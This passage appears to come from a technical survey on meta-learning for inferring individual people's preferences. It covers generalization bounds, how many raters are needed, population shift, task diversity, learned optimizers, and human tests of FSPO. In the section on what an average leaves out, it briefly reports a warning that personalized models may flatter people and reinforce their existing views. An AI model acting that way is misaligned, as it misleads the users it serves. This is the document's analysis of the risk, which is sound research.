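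In *PACOH*, Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to losses with no upper limit, such as the logarithmic loss, and found a form that takes much less computation to optimize. Their method learned something useful from as few as five tasks. The guarantee behind it can be weak, though, because the bound contains two adjustable numbers, and the setting that makes training simplest leaves a gap that no amount of data removes. The gap is at least 0.25 for a loss between 0 and 1. Rothfuss and colleagues note that this setting can still be the better one when data are scarce, because its penalties shrink faster.

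These bounds cover only systems that pass on what they have learned as a prior. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024) removes this restriction, so its bound also applies to learned features and learned optimizers. The bound is also much tighter. With 100 people, ten examples each, δ = 0.05 and every divergence set to zero, as if training had changed nothing, Amit and Meir's penalties still add up to 0.97, which is almost no guarantee for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The newer bound's penalties add up to 0.26, mainly because it pools all 1,000 examples, while Amit and Meir's formula treats each person's ten as a separate small sample.

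Even 0.26 is large. Part of it comes from measuring training loss on the same examples the inner loop learned from, so the bound has to allow for memorization. A procedure scored on a separate query set doesn't need this allowance.

Other recent work gets stronger results by studying narrower problems. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) considers tasks that involve many measurements but differ along only k shared directions. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, the number of training tasks a transformer needs grows with k and doesn't depend on the number of measurements. If people differ in only a few ways, as the two base functions in Meta Reward Modeling might suggest, training on a modest number of people could be enough. But the result covers one idealized classification problem, and nobody has shown that preferences have this structure.

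Researchers often use the theory to design a training objective and then depart from it. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its objective includes extra terms that are not part of the theorem. A system trained this way may work well, but training with a PAC-Bayesian objective does not by itself guarantee its performance.

### Counting raters

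For preference data, Barreto and colleagues derive a simpler bound. They draw m raters from a population and n comparisons from each. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the sample differs from the average loss on the whole population by at most

ε = (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

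W is the variance in loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. B is the variance between people in their average loss. The raters are independent, but comparisons from the same rater are not, because they resemble each other, so the proof first averages each rater's n losses. Each rater's average has variance W/n + B. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for means of independent bounded quantities, then limits how far the mean of these averages is likely to be from its expected value.

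Suppose that δ = 0.05, W = 0.05 and B = 0.01.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest gap, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 |

Going from ten comparisons per rater to infinitely many barely reduces the gap, because it removes W/n but leaves B. Collecting 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 raters instead of 100 cuts the gap by more than half. These gaps are larger than they look because the loss is rescaled. If the designers cap the loss at the value for a predicted probability of one in a thousand, guessing has a rescaled loss of only 0.10, and a gap of 0.048 is nearly half of that.

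Barreto and colleagues point out that, for a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one comparison from each of as many raters as possible. This is good advice for estimating a loss, but it can't be followed exactly when training a procedure to adapt, because the outer loop needs a support set and a query set from the same person. Suppose every support set takes ten comparisons and the total budget is 1,000. If W and B stay the same, the best division is about 71 people with four query comparisons each, which gives a gap of 0.069. One query comparison each from 90 people gives 0.085, and ten each from 50 people gives 0.078.

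Their experiments are consistent with the general direction of the theory. As they increased the number of simulated raters in training from 20 to 100, accuracy on new raters rose. However, they also trained for longer when there were more raters, to keep the number of examples per rater roughly constant, so 100 raters came with five times as much training as 20. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more raters from that of more data, and it doesn't test the advice about dividing a fixed budget.

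They also varied how much the raters disagreed. An ordinary reward model got worse as disagreement grew, while the adaptive one barely changed as long as it had at least 32 learned features. This fits the formula. When people disagree, a predictor that ignores who is choosing predicts some people's choices much worse than others', which makes B large, and adapting to each person can reduce it. When everyone agrees, the ability to adapt doesn't help, and it weakens the guarantee by enlarging the family of possible predictors.

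### From a fixed predictor to a trained one

The formula for ε applies to a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data, such as a finished procedure scored on people who took no part in its training. Training picks the predictor that looks best on the sample, and some predictors look good by luck. Barreto and colleagues' second proposition allows for this. Let N be the number of predictors needed to imitate every member of the family to within α in loss. Then the loss of the trained predictor exceeds that of the best one in the family by at most

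2ε + 4α, with g = ln(2N/δ) in place of ln(2/δ).

W and B now refer to the predictor in the family whose loss varies most. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the family gets larger. With 1,000 raters, one comparison each and the same variances as before, the bound for choosing among a million predictors is about 0.10.

A neural network with 2 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, could be any of 2 to the power of 32 billion functions. With the same variances, the bound falls below 1 only with about 40 billion raters, several times the number of people alive. Trained networks clearly generalize from far fewer, so the theory leaves out whatever lets them do this. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) likewise says that bounds that must hold for a whole family of functions at once tend to be loose for deep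 learning and meta-learning.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound for a much simpler family, logistic regression on fixed numerical summaries of the user, the prompt and the answers. If the summaries and the weights each have length at most 1, the gap to the best model is at most about 0.24 with 1,000 raters and 0.07 with 10,000, again with one comparison each. These bounds are at least informative. But a model that adds up contributions from the user and from each answer, as the proposition describes, can't represent one person liking long answers and another disliking them, so this family is apparently too simple to personalize.

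### When a new person has supplied only a few examples

The bounds so far assume that the predictor already has what it needs to serve each user. Barreto and colleagues extend them to new people by treating adaptation to a small support set as part of the predictor, so the same bounds apply without change.

The extra error from having few examples doesn't disappear. It raises the loss itself, while the bounds limit only the difference between the measured loss and the true one. In the experiments with simulated raters, it was large:

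| Comparisons from a new rater | Accuracy of the adapted model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The ordinary reward model scored 62.6%, so users with five comparisons or fewer would have been better off without personalization. More training raters might improve the features, but could not identify which of the 8,192 possible combinations of likes and dislikes a new person has.

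*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a limit on how much an ideal Bayesian predictor's remaining doubt about the type of task can add to the variance of its prediction. If predictions lie between −1 and 1, the addition is at most five times the probability still assigned to the wrong types. After the stranger in the first section takes the cheapest flight four times in five, that probability is about 2%, so the limit is about 0.1. The actual addition is about 0.009. The result assumes that the right type is on the predictor's list, so it doesn't apply to the traveller who dislikes stops.

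### When the new people come from a different population

Suppose now that the deployment population P′ differs from the training population P. Assume that people of the same kind behave the same way in both. For any fixed procedure with a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss can then differ between the two by at most the total variation distance:

TV(P, P′) = ½ Σ_θ |P(θ) − P′(θ)|

where the sum runs over all kinds of people θ. If 10% of users are of kinds absent from training, and the others appear in their old proportions, this distance is 0.10. One can check the result directly. If the procedure has an average loss of L on familiar kinds of people and the worst possible loss, 1, on the rest, its overall loss is 0.9L + 0.1, an increase of 0.1(1 − L).

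With 1,000 raters and one comparison each, the combined limit is therefore 0.022 + 0.10, or about 0.12. Another million raters from the old population would remove most of the 0.022 but would not reduce the 0.10. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a similar result by Fallah and colleagues for methods that learn a starting point. For tasks already seen in training, their bound tightens with more tasks and more examples, but for unseen tasks it loosens as the distribution of new tasks differs more from the training distribution.

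The distance between two populations gives the worst-case loss, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Barreto and colleagues tested on simulated people who liked each of the 13 text features with probability 0.65, after training on raters who liked them with a different probability. If the training probability is 0.5, the distance between the populations is about 0.43, which is large enough for the bound to allow a disastrous loss. The mismatch reduced accuracy, but far less for the adaptive model than for the ordinary one, and the adaptive model's accuracy didn't fall steadily as the training probability approached 0.5. The new people's preferences still depended on the same 13 features as the training raters' preferences, so the learned features remained useful. People who care about something no training rater cared about would be a harder test.

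Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, develop bounds specifically for shifted populations. One of their examples is a health application trained on users who don't represent the people it will serve. When all the training data come from the old population, their bound on the average gap contains the term

√[2σ²(KL(P ‖ P′) + I)]

where P and P′ now stand for the distributions of the records people produce. The quantity I measures how much the learned procedure depends on any one training person's data, and σ² is ¼ for a loss between 0 and 1. As the number of people grows, I should fall towards zero, but the divergence stays. With 10% of users of new kinds, the divergence is at most ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, and the term is at most about 0.23. That is more than twice the limit from the total variation distance. For the gap between the trained procedure and the best one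 for the new population, the shift can count twice.

Because of the direction of the divergence, KL(P ‖ P′) is infinite if the training data include records that no real user could produce. A designer who adds eccentric simulated users to broaden the training population could therefore lose this guarantee, even if the additions do no harm. In the total variation distance, they would count only in proportion to their share of the training data.

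Calculating any of these bounds requires knowing how the new population differs from the old one. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant distributions are generally unknown. In their PAC-Bayesian bound, the shift enters through the ratio of how common each training task is in the two populations, so calculating the bound requires knowing how common each training person's kind is among future users. The shift term is the same whatever the system learns, so their training method can leave it out when minimizing the bound. Designers can therefore train the system without knowing the shift, but they need to know it to calculate the guarantee.

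Data from the new population can reduce the shift term. Jose and colleagues weight the old data by α and the new data by 1 − α, which multiplies the shift term by α. With equal weights, it would fall from 0.23 to about 0.11, but if only a few new people are available, giving their data more weight adds sampling error. If a procedure is trained entirely on simulated users, and none of them behaves exactly like any real person, the total variation distance between the two populations is 1 and the bound places no limit on the loss. A better guarantee would need evidence that the differences between simulated and real users don't matter for inferring what people want.

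### What an average leaves out

Baxter notes that a low average loss can hide people whom the procedure serves badly, and uses Markov's inequality to limit how many there can be. The share of people with a loss of at least γ is at most the average loss divided by γ. If the average is 0.10, at most 20% of people can have a loss of 0.5 or more. This bound is weak. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling was wrong about 35% of the time on average and 62% of the time for the worst-served tenth of new users. Markov's inequality would have allowed up to 56% of users to have an error rate that high.

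The inequality also doesn't identify who those people are. If the designers know of a group that matters, they can apply the bound to its members alone, but then only the raters in that group count. For a group that makes up 5% of 1,000 raters, with one comparison each and the same variances, the gap rises from 0.022 to 0.12. Checking many groups at once makes it larger still. Barreto and colleagues describe a proposal by Chakraborty and colleagues to train a single system for the worst-served group, using a MaxMin objective. This would change whose preferences the system is trained to satisfy, but a guarantee for each group would still require enough people from it.

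Every bound also applies only to the loss the trainers measured. Shah and colleagues' networks predicted 72% of moves but recovered almost nothing about rewards, and they could still have had an excellent guarantee for their predictions. When the training data comes from simulated people, the guarantee can cover the inferred wants, but the distance between simulated and real people may be large enough to make it useless. That distance may be small when the data comes from real people, but then the guarantee covers only their choices. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalized models may flatter people and reinforce their existing views, and a procedure that did this could predict their choices very well.

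## How varied training must be for the procedure to work outside it

Generalization bounds limit the worst that can happen when new people differ from the training population, but they don't predict what a trained network will do with an unfamiliar person. Researchers have studied how networks behave on unfamiliar cases mostly with problems much simpler than human preferences, where they can control exactly how far a new case is from the training cases.

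### Tasks on a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem with the same form as the flight task. Each task is a list of ten weights, w. A transformer reads up to 50 examples, each with ten random numbers x and the value y = w·x, and predicts the value for a new x. Here x can stand for the features of an option, w for what a person wants and y for the person's rating. The transformer learns from the examples without changing its parameters, which is known as in-context learning.

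Every w had length 1, so each task was a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The training tasks came from a cap, meaning all the points within some angle of a fixed pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve networks on caps from 15° to 180° and tested each one at every distance from the pole. The farthest test tasks were almost exactly opposite the pole, like a person who wants the reverse of what a typical person in the training set wants.

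Networks trained on caps below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere, including on the part of the sphere left out of training. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the values, the threshold rose to about 135°. Networks trained on smaller caps, from 45° upwards, already had some success outside them.

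A 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, because most of that surface lies near the equator, and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. The networks therefore extended what they had learned to only the last few per cent of tasks, although these were also the most distant ones. In three dimensions a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, yet the threshold was still around 120°. The threshold thus seems to depend on how far away the missing tasks are, not on what share of all tasks they make up. Making the network deeper didn't move it either.

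The exact angle probably doesn't carry over to other problems. The threshold was about 135° in a variant where the network is given only whether w·x is positive. This variant is closer to preference data, because it is like watching someone who always picks the better of two options whose features differ by x. For a nonlinear problem, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks.

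### Why the specialist wins when examples are few

An exact Bayesian predictor could not have done what the networks trained on wide caps did. Its prior gives every task outside the cap a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that. Suppose the training cap is 120° and the true task lies at the opposite pole. With plenty of evidence, the Bayesian predictor settles on the nearest task in the cap, which is 60° away. Its expected squared error is then

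2 − 2 cos 60° = 1

which is no better than predicting zero every time. The trained networks had errors close to zero on such tasks. As Goddard and colleagues point out, they could do this only because they had not learned the exact Bayesian solution for their training tasks.

The networks probably learned a general rule because using one barely increased their training error. Ordinary least squares can recover any ten weights from ten noise-free examples. With a wide cap and up to 50 examples, knowing the cap adds little, so learning where it ends would barely reduce training error. Noise keeps prior knowledge useful over more examples, which may be why it raises the threshold. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior, if any, would reproduce the networks' behaviour.

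Prior knowledge helps much more when the cap is narrow. If every training task lies within 15° of the pole, a network that predicts as though the task were the pole has an expected squared error of at most 0.07 with no examples. Least squares, choosing the smallest weights that fit, has an expected error of 0.5 after five examples, because those examples give information about only five of the ten directions. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on narrow caps beat least squares when examples were few. With many examples, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even inside that cap.

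Value inference usually has to work with a few noisy comparisons from each person, so a procedure specialized to the training population tends to look best. Developers who test procedures on held-out people from that same population will probably choose the specialized one, and its weakness will appear only when it is used on someone outside that population.

### The number of tasks and their variety

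Earlier work focused on how many tasks a network trains on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew a fixed list of tasks, each with eight weights, from a bell-curve distribution. They trained transformers only on that list, then tested them on new tasks from the same distribution. These new tasks are like new people from the training population, whereas Goddard and colleagues tested kinds of people whom training had excluded.

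Networks trained on few tasks behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior includes only the training tasks. They did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. The behaviour changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples of each task made the networks rely more on the training tasks, while above it, more examples moved them towards ridge regression, a form of least squares that is the ideal solution for the whole distribution of tasks. A smaller network switched at about 2,900 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. Adding layers or widening the network raised it, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks.

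These numbers don't convert into numbers of people, because the threshold also depends on how many weights a task has and how noisy the examples are. The direction of the effect still matters, because developers tend to build personalization on ever larger models, and a training population big enough to make a small network generalize might let a larger one memorize.

Goddard and colleagues varied both quantities together, training 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every width. The results fall into three regimes:

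| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Works | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Works | Works |

Widening the cap without adding tasks can make a network fail even inside the cap, probably because the tasks are then spread too thinly. Replacing 1,000 similar training users with 1,000 very different ones could therefore make the procedure worse for everybody, if 1,000 is too few to cover the wider range.

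The length of training also matters. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model trained on documents about a limited number of topics. When the topics are varied enough, the model first learns a general solution, but one specialized to the training topics eventually replaces it. More variety delays this replacement. If value-inference procedures behave the same way, further training on the same people could remove an ability that an earlier version had, even as the training loss kept falling.

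Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of which new tasks a network can handle. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they prove that training on several families of tasks is enough for any mixture of those families, including mixtures that never occur in training. For tasks at an angle θ to everything the training tasks span, the squared error with unlimited examples is

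q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of directions in which the training tasks vary and σ² is the noise. Tests on a small GPT-2 network agreed with the formula.

Suppose some training travellers care only about price and others only about speed. A procedure of this kind can serve someone who cares about both. If a traveller puts a weight of 0.8 on price and 0.6 on avoiding stops, then sin²θ is 0.36, and 36% of the variation in that traveller's ratings stays unpredictable however many ratings the traveller provides. For a traveller who cares only about stops, the procedure can't predict any of the variation.

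This account does not explain the 120° threshold, because even the tasks in a 15° cap span all ten dimensions. Training tasks that span the right directions seem necessary but not sufficient. Goddard and colleagues also list other changes that have made transformers fail, such as a new distribution of x or a new kind of relationship between x and y. The second is like meeting people whose choices don't follow from a weighted sum.

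### Evidence from less artificial settings

The sharp threshold has so far appeared only in small networks on mathematical problems. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) proposes an experiment to look for it in large pretrained models.

Studies of simulated agents suggest that variety in training is generally important. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learns new games in a large virtual world. Enlarging the pool of training tasks always improved its median performance, and with a small pool it overfitted. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both the rules of a grid world and the rewards in it. More variety in either helped, but the gap between training and test closed only with a diverse mixture of both. In inferring human values, the rewards correspond to what people want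 and the rules to the situations in which they choose. Simulating thousands of different travellers but showing them all the same style of menu therefore varies the rewards but not the rules.

The closest test on real people's records comes from Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*. Their system turns a text profile compiled from a user's history into a small set of changes to a language model's parameters. To test it on unusual users, they grouped the profiles by similarity and held back small, isolated groups. Increasing the share of available training users from 20% to 100% made almost no difference, but drawing the training users from 50 groups instead of 10 raised the unusual users' score on classification tasks from about 0.508 to 0.560, where 1 is perfect.

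The improvement was gradual, with no sign of a threshold. Even with the full training population, the benefit to unusual users varied by task. The system tagged films correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the unpersonalized model. It identified which paper a researcher would cite 57.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the unpersonalized model and 60.0% for a model given a summary of the user's history in the prompt. Similarity between profiles largely reflects what people write about. Two users with the same interests and opposite values could easily land in the same group, so measuring variety by profile similarity might miss the differences that matter for value inference.

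*MoF* (2026) also suggests that the number of training users matters little once there are enough. This personalization method did better with 30 to 50 training users than an earlier method did with 100, and its results stayed steady as the number rose to 300. Its developers also tested it on 1,000 new users. The steady results could mean that a few dozen people are enough, or that the users added later were much like the first.

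### Learned optimizers

Researchers have more experience with using learned optimizers far outside their training. An optimizer is the rule for changing a neural network's parameters during training. Most engineers use a hand-designed rule such as Adam and find a good step size by trial and error. A learned optimizer is instead a small network that computes the change to each parameter from its gradient and some recent history. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains another network. In the outer loop, its designers adjust it so that this training goes better. Here, a "task" is a network to be trained on some data.

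Early learned optimizers often became unstable on longer runs or larger networks than those in their meta-training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that, on long runs, every error changes the point from which all later steps start, so errors build up and failures tend to come late. Meta-training kept restarting from fresh networks, and most of it went to the early steps, which the optimizer had already learned to handle.

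*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) tried to overcome such problems with scale. Its optimizer was trained on thousands of varied tasks, using about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips. On more than 14% of the test tasks, it was over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) found weaker results on four tasks from an outside benchmark. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of them, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam at default settings. Rezk and colleagues suspect that the original test tasks were more like VeLO's training tasks than the benchmark was. VeLO also needs the length of the run to be set in advance, and it reached some of the targets only with certain settings. It later failed on networks with more than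 600 million parameters.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, instead trained a learned optimizer on a few small tasks for 24 GPU-hours. To vary these tasks, they divided a network's initial parameters by a random number τ and multiplied them by τ whenever the network ran. The network computes the same function at the start but responds differently to each update, which gives the optimizer a new task. They also trained the update rule before the schedule that sets the step size, which reduced overfitting to the training tasks. Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks it had not been trained on, but it still did not generalize to very large networks.

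Its successor worked on tasks far larger than those it had learned from. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) meta-trained an optimizer for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying images of 8 × 8 pixels. On ImageNet classification, a task about 30,000 times larger than any in its meta-training and 25 times longer, the optimizer beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also stayed stable and competitive when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those in its meta-training.

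Training on four tasks thus generalized further than VeLO's training on thousands. This is partly due to the artificial variety from random rescaling, without which the loss on a small language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42. It is also because Celo2 learns less. Its designers fixed the overall size of each update, added a processing step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, and used AdamW for some parameters. They also left the step size for the user to tune. The network only had to learn a rule for the direction of each update, and that rule seems to be much the same for small and large networks.

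Huang and colleagues kept the four image tasks but changed the training method to one they call ELO. At first, ELO makes the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one. It also often restarts a run from the point where the loss was lowest, just before the run went wrong. A simple learned optimizer that had reached only 32% accuracy with one type of ImageNet classifier reached 75% when trained with ELO. Celo2 trained with ELO beat AdamW on every task they tried.

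Choi, Maulana and Jung (October 2026) reduced meta-training to 0.87 GPU-hours in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. Their optimizer learns only how much weight to give averages of past gradients. Compared with Adam at default settings, it was 5.3% better on average across 12 unfamiliar tasks, while a tuned Adam was 2.9% better.

Good hand-designed optimizers still match or beat the learned ones in a number of places:

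| Learned optimizer | Meta-training | Where hand-designed optimizers still hold up |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Thousands of tasks, 4,000 TPU-months | Lower training loss on three of four benchmark tasks |
| Celo2 | Four small image tasks, 4.5 GPU-hours | Muon is about level on a small language model, and AdamW on Atari games |
| Celo2 trained with ELO | The same four tasks, under 7 GPU-hours | Muon wins on the language model with 1.3 billion parameters |
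| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | Four tiny tasks, 0.87 GPU-hours | Tuned rivals win on 4 of 12 tasks, including image classification with a transformer |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across network sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Celo2 also depends on the user's tuning. When Choi and colleagues ran it with a recommended configuration, without tuning it for each task, it did 6% worse on average than Adam at default settings. In Choi and colleagues' largest test of their own optimizer, it tied with Adam on a language model with 110 million parameters. Both ended with a loss of 7.41, about twice that of a model 25 times smaller, so neither seems to have trained the model well, which makes the tie hard to interpret.

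### From networks to people

Celo2 is the most encouraging precedent for a procedure that learns from simple simulated users and then has to serve real ones, but the comparison is weakest on the conditions that made its success possible. Researchers can make as many training problems as they like by rescaling networks, and each is a real training problem for which lower loss is the right goal. They can also generate simulated people by changing the weights in a program, but this doesn't tell them whether any real person chooses that way. For example, if every simulated user chooses flights by a weighted sum of price, duration and stops, a thousand more variations on that sum still won't represent someone who books flights to please a parent.

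An optimizer's failures are also easy to see, because the loss stops falling or shoots upwards, often within hours. The engineer can then lower the step size or go back to Adam. ELO also uses the loss during meta-training to find the part of a run that needs more practice. A wrong estimate of someone's values may produce no such sign, as with the traveller who disliked stops but was mistaken for a thrifty one. If the assistant then shows this person mostly cheap flights, their later choices will contain even less evidence of the mistake.

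The tasks also have to share some structure that the procedure can learn. Celo2's results suggest that small image classifiers and large language models respond to updates in similar ways. All the tasks in Goddard and colleagues' main experiments were linear. Qiu and colleagues found transfer from flights to hotels and shopping, which suggests that consumer tastes share some structure too. Nobody has shown the same for moral or political commitments, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two people's values comparable to the angle on the sphere.

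The analogy still supports some practical conclusions. Training on a small set of tasks can transfer to very different ones, so a procedure trained on a narrow simulated population won't necessarily fail. VeLO's history is a reason to distrust a test set that the developers assembled themselves, even one with many tasks, because it may resemble the training set in ways they haven't noticed. The failures on long runs suggest that if a procedure will be used with the same person for years, its designers should train and test it on long histories, including ones in which its earlier recommendations influenced the person's choices.

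Celo2 also shows the benefit of learning less and leaving a sensitive setting, the step size, to the user. A value-inference procedure could similarly learn how to interpret choices and let the person set how far the system may act on its estimate without asking. But an engineer can tune the step size by comparing losses across several runs, while the person would have no such measure to help them judge how far to trust the estimate.

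## What happened when real people replaced simulated ones

Only a test on real people can show whether a procedure that learned from simulated people is useful. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns rewards from people's judgements. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers in this field tested fewer than half of their proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves. The paper also reports a small test of its own, in which eight people rated how agents behaved in simulated environments. Performance differed only slightly between human and simulated ratings. This is encouraging, but each environment had a built-in score, so the simulated ratings already reflected roughly what people would look for. What an individual wants is harder to simulate because people don't all share a single score.

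### Making synthetic people varied and consistent

FSPO adapts to a person using that person's comparisons, which are included in its prompt. Singh and colleagues trained it on people simulated by language models. They borrowed domain randomization, the practice of training in varied simulations, which OpenAI had used for its robot hand. They treated each synthetic person as a separate simulated world and varied these people widely so that a real person would be one more variation.

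For general questions, the researchers took combinations of age, gender and location and generated 30 personas for each, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o wrote the questions, including some that anyone might ask and others suited to people with a particular trait, such as a question about retirement from an older person.

The answers also had to differ, since a choice between two nearly identical answers reveals little about a person. When the researchers sampled ten answers to the same question from Llama 3.2 3B, the average similarity in meaning was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. They therefore had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each one. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints included watching online videos and taking a class. This, combined with using several language models, lowered the similarity to 0.71.

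Short personas leave most preferences open, which made the labels inconsistent. If a persona doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might choose vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues had a model go through each persona's comparisons. Whenever the description didn't settle a choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona so that later labels would agree with it. The researchers then relabelled the data. They also showed the labelling model every pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the order changed the choice.

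These additions to the personas lowered the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where a coin toss has 0.69. For a single label, that is like going from getting the same answer about 65% of the time to getting it about 97% of the time. Finally, the researchers checked how often personas disagreed and generated new data when they disagreed too much, because some overlap between people lets a system use what it learned from one person to understand the next.

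Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices keep the personas from being stereotypes. This seems right, but random choices also weaken the correlations between tastes. A real person's choice of vegan cake is evidence about many other things they might like, and settling each open question by chance removes some of that evidence. A population with 97% stable labels is also probably much more consistent than any group of real people.

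The table shows win rates against the unpersonalized Llama model, for new questions and synthetic users in three domains.

| Test on synthetic users | Comparisons in the prompt, no training | FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Film and book reviews, familiar kinds of user | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Reviews, new combinations of traits | 59.1% | 73.6% |
| Explanations for five education levels | 92.4% | 97.8% |
| Explanations for 550 varied users | 81.4% | 91.8% |
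| General questions, 1,500 users | 63.2% | 82.6% |

Singh and colleagues report an average win rate of 87% across domains. That average includes explanations for different education levels, where an untrained model already does very well with the comparisons in its prompt, so general questions are a better test. FSPO's win rate on general questions was 65.7% with one comparison from the user, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. A model apparently trained without any comparisons reached 72.4%, so FSPO seems to have needed more than four before personalization helped.

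FSPO can write a description of the user it has inferred. In one example, the true persona was a 53-year-old travel writer who valued spontaneity and long-term financial security, enjoyed dark humour, and was interested in living in a van. FSPO described a thoughtful nature lover who cared about human connection and sustainability more than possessions. When the user asked for volunteering ideas, most of the suggestions were environmental. Singh and colleagues regard the description as a good match. It fits parts of the persona, such as her interest in compassionate choices, but it would also fit many other people, and the true description doesn't mention the environment.

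### Fifty people judge the answers

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific. Each person chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices to personalize its answers to eleven more. For each new question, the person chose between FSPO's answer and a baseline's, shown in random order. People preferred FSPO's answers to the original Llama model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate varied answers from the same synthetic data 72.3% of the time. The researchers kept all answers to about 250 words, in plain paragraphs and with the same number of viewpoints, so length and formatting probably don't explain the result.

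The change of users may not explain the whole fall from 82.6% to 68.2%, because the judge changed too. In the synthetic test, GPT-4o was given the full persona and judged the answers by much the same procedure that had produced the training labels. The design of *PRISM-X* (2026) helps to separate these effects. For each human participant, GPT-4o simulates a user with that person's profile and ranks the same four models. In one condition it ranks them after reading the person's own conversations, and in the other after holding new ones.

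The 68.2% result also doesn't show how much FSPO learned about each individual. The human study didn't include the model trained without comparisons, which had most of FSPO's advantage in the synthetic test, and nobody ran a mismatched-user test. The result is very unlikely to be chance, although the researchers' significance test treats all judgments as independent, and each person gave several. It is good evidence that training on synthetic people produced answers real people liked, but weaker evidence that FSPO inferred what each person wanted.

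The participants were also unusually well matched to the training population. According to the main text, they were evenly split across genders and continents, two of the traits used to build the personas. The appendix, however, describes an unfiltered Prolific sample. Either way, the researchers used each participant's age group, gender and continent to choose the questions.

Singh and colleagues also left out questions about values, because personalized answers about politics or values could reinforce people's biases or amplify harmful views. A typical question was what to do in San Francisco at the weekend. The precaution is reasonable, but it means their human study is about tastes rather than values.

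Singh and colleagues did run FSPO on PRISM, which contains many value-laden conversations with real people. It predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, against 61.7% for a model that treated everyone alike. The best method in Cai and colleagues' tests predicted only 65.2% of the choices of unseen PRISM users. FSPO's lead over that method is too large to accept without knowing more about the setup, which Singh and colleagues describe in a single paragraph that doesn't explain how they divided the comparisons. If several comparisons came from one conversation and shared the same winning answer, for example, a model that saw some of them in its prompt could recognize the winner in the others.

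### Flight choices by 500 people

Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma 2 9B on conversations with their 624 simulated travellers. In the first version's training conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. In the second's, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Both versions trained only on flights. The table gives their accuracy after five rounds with simulated users.

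| How Gemma learned | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| From the right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| From the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Reference for comparison | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

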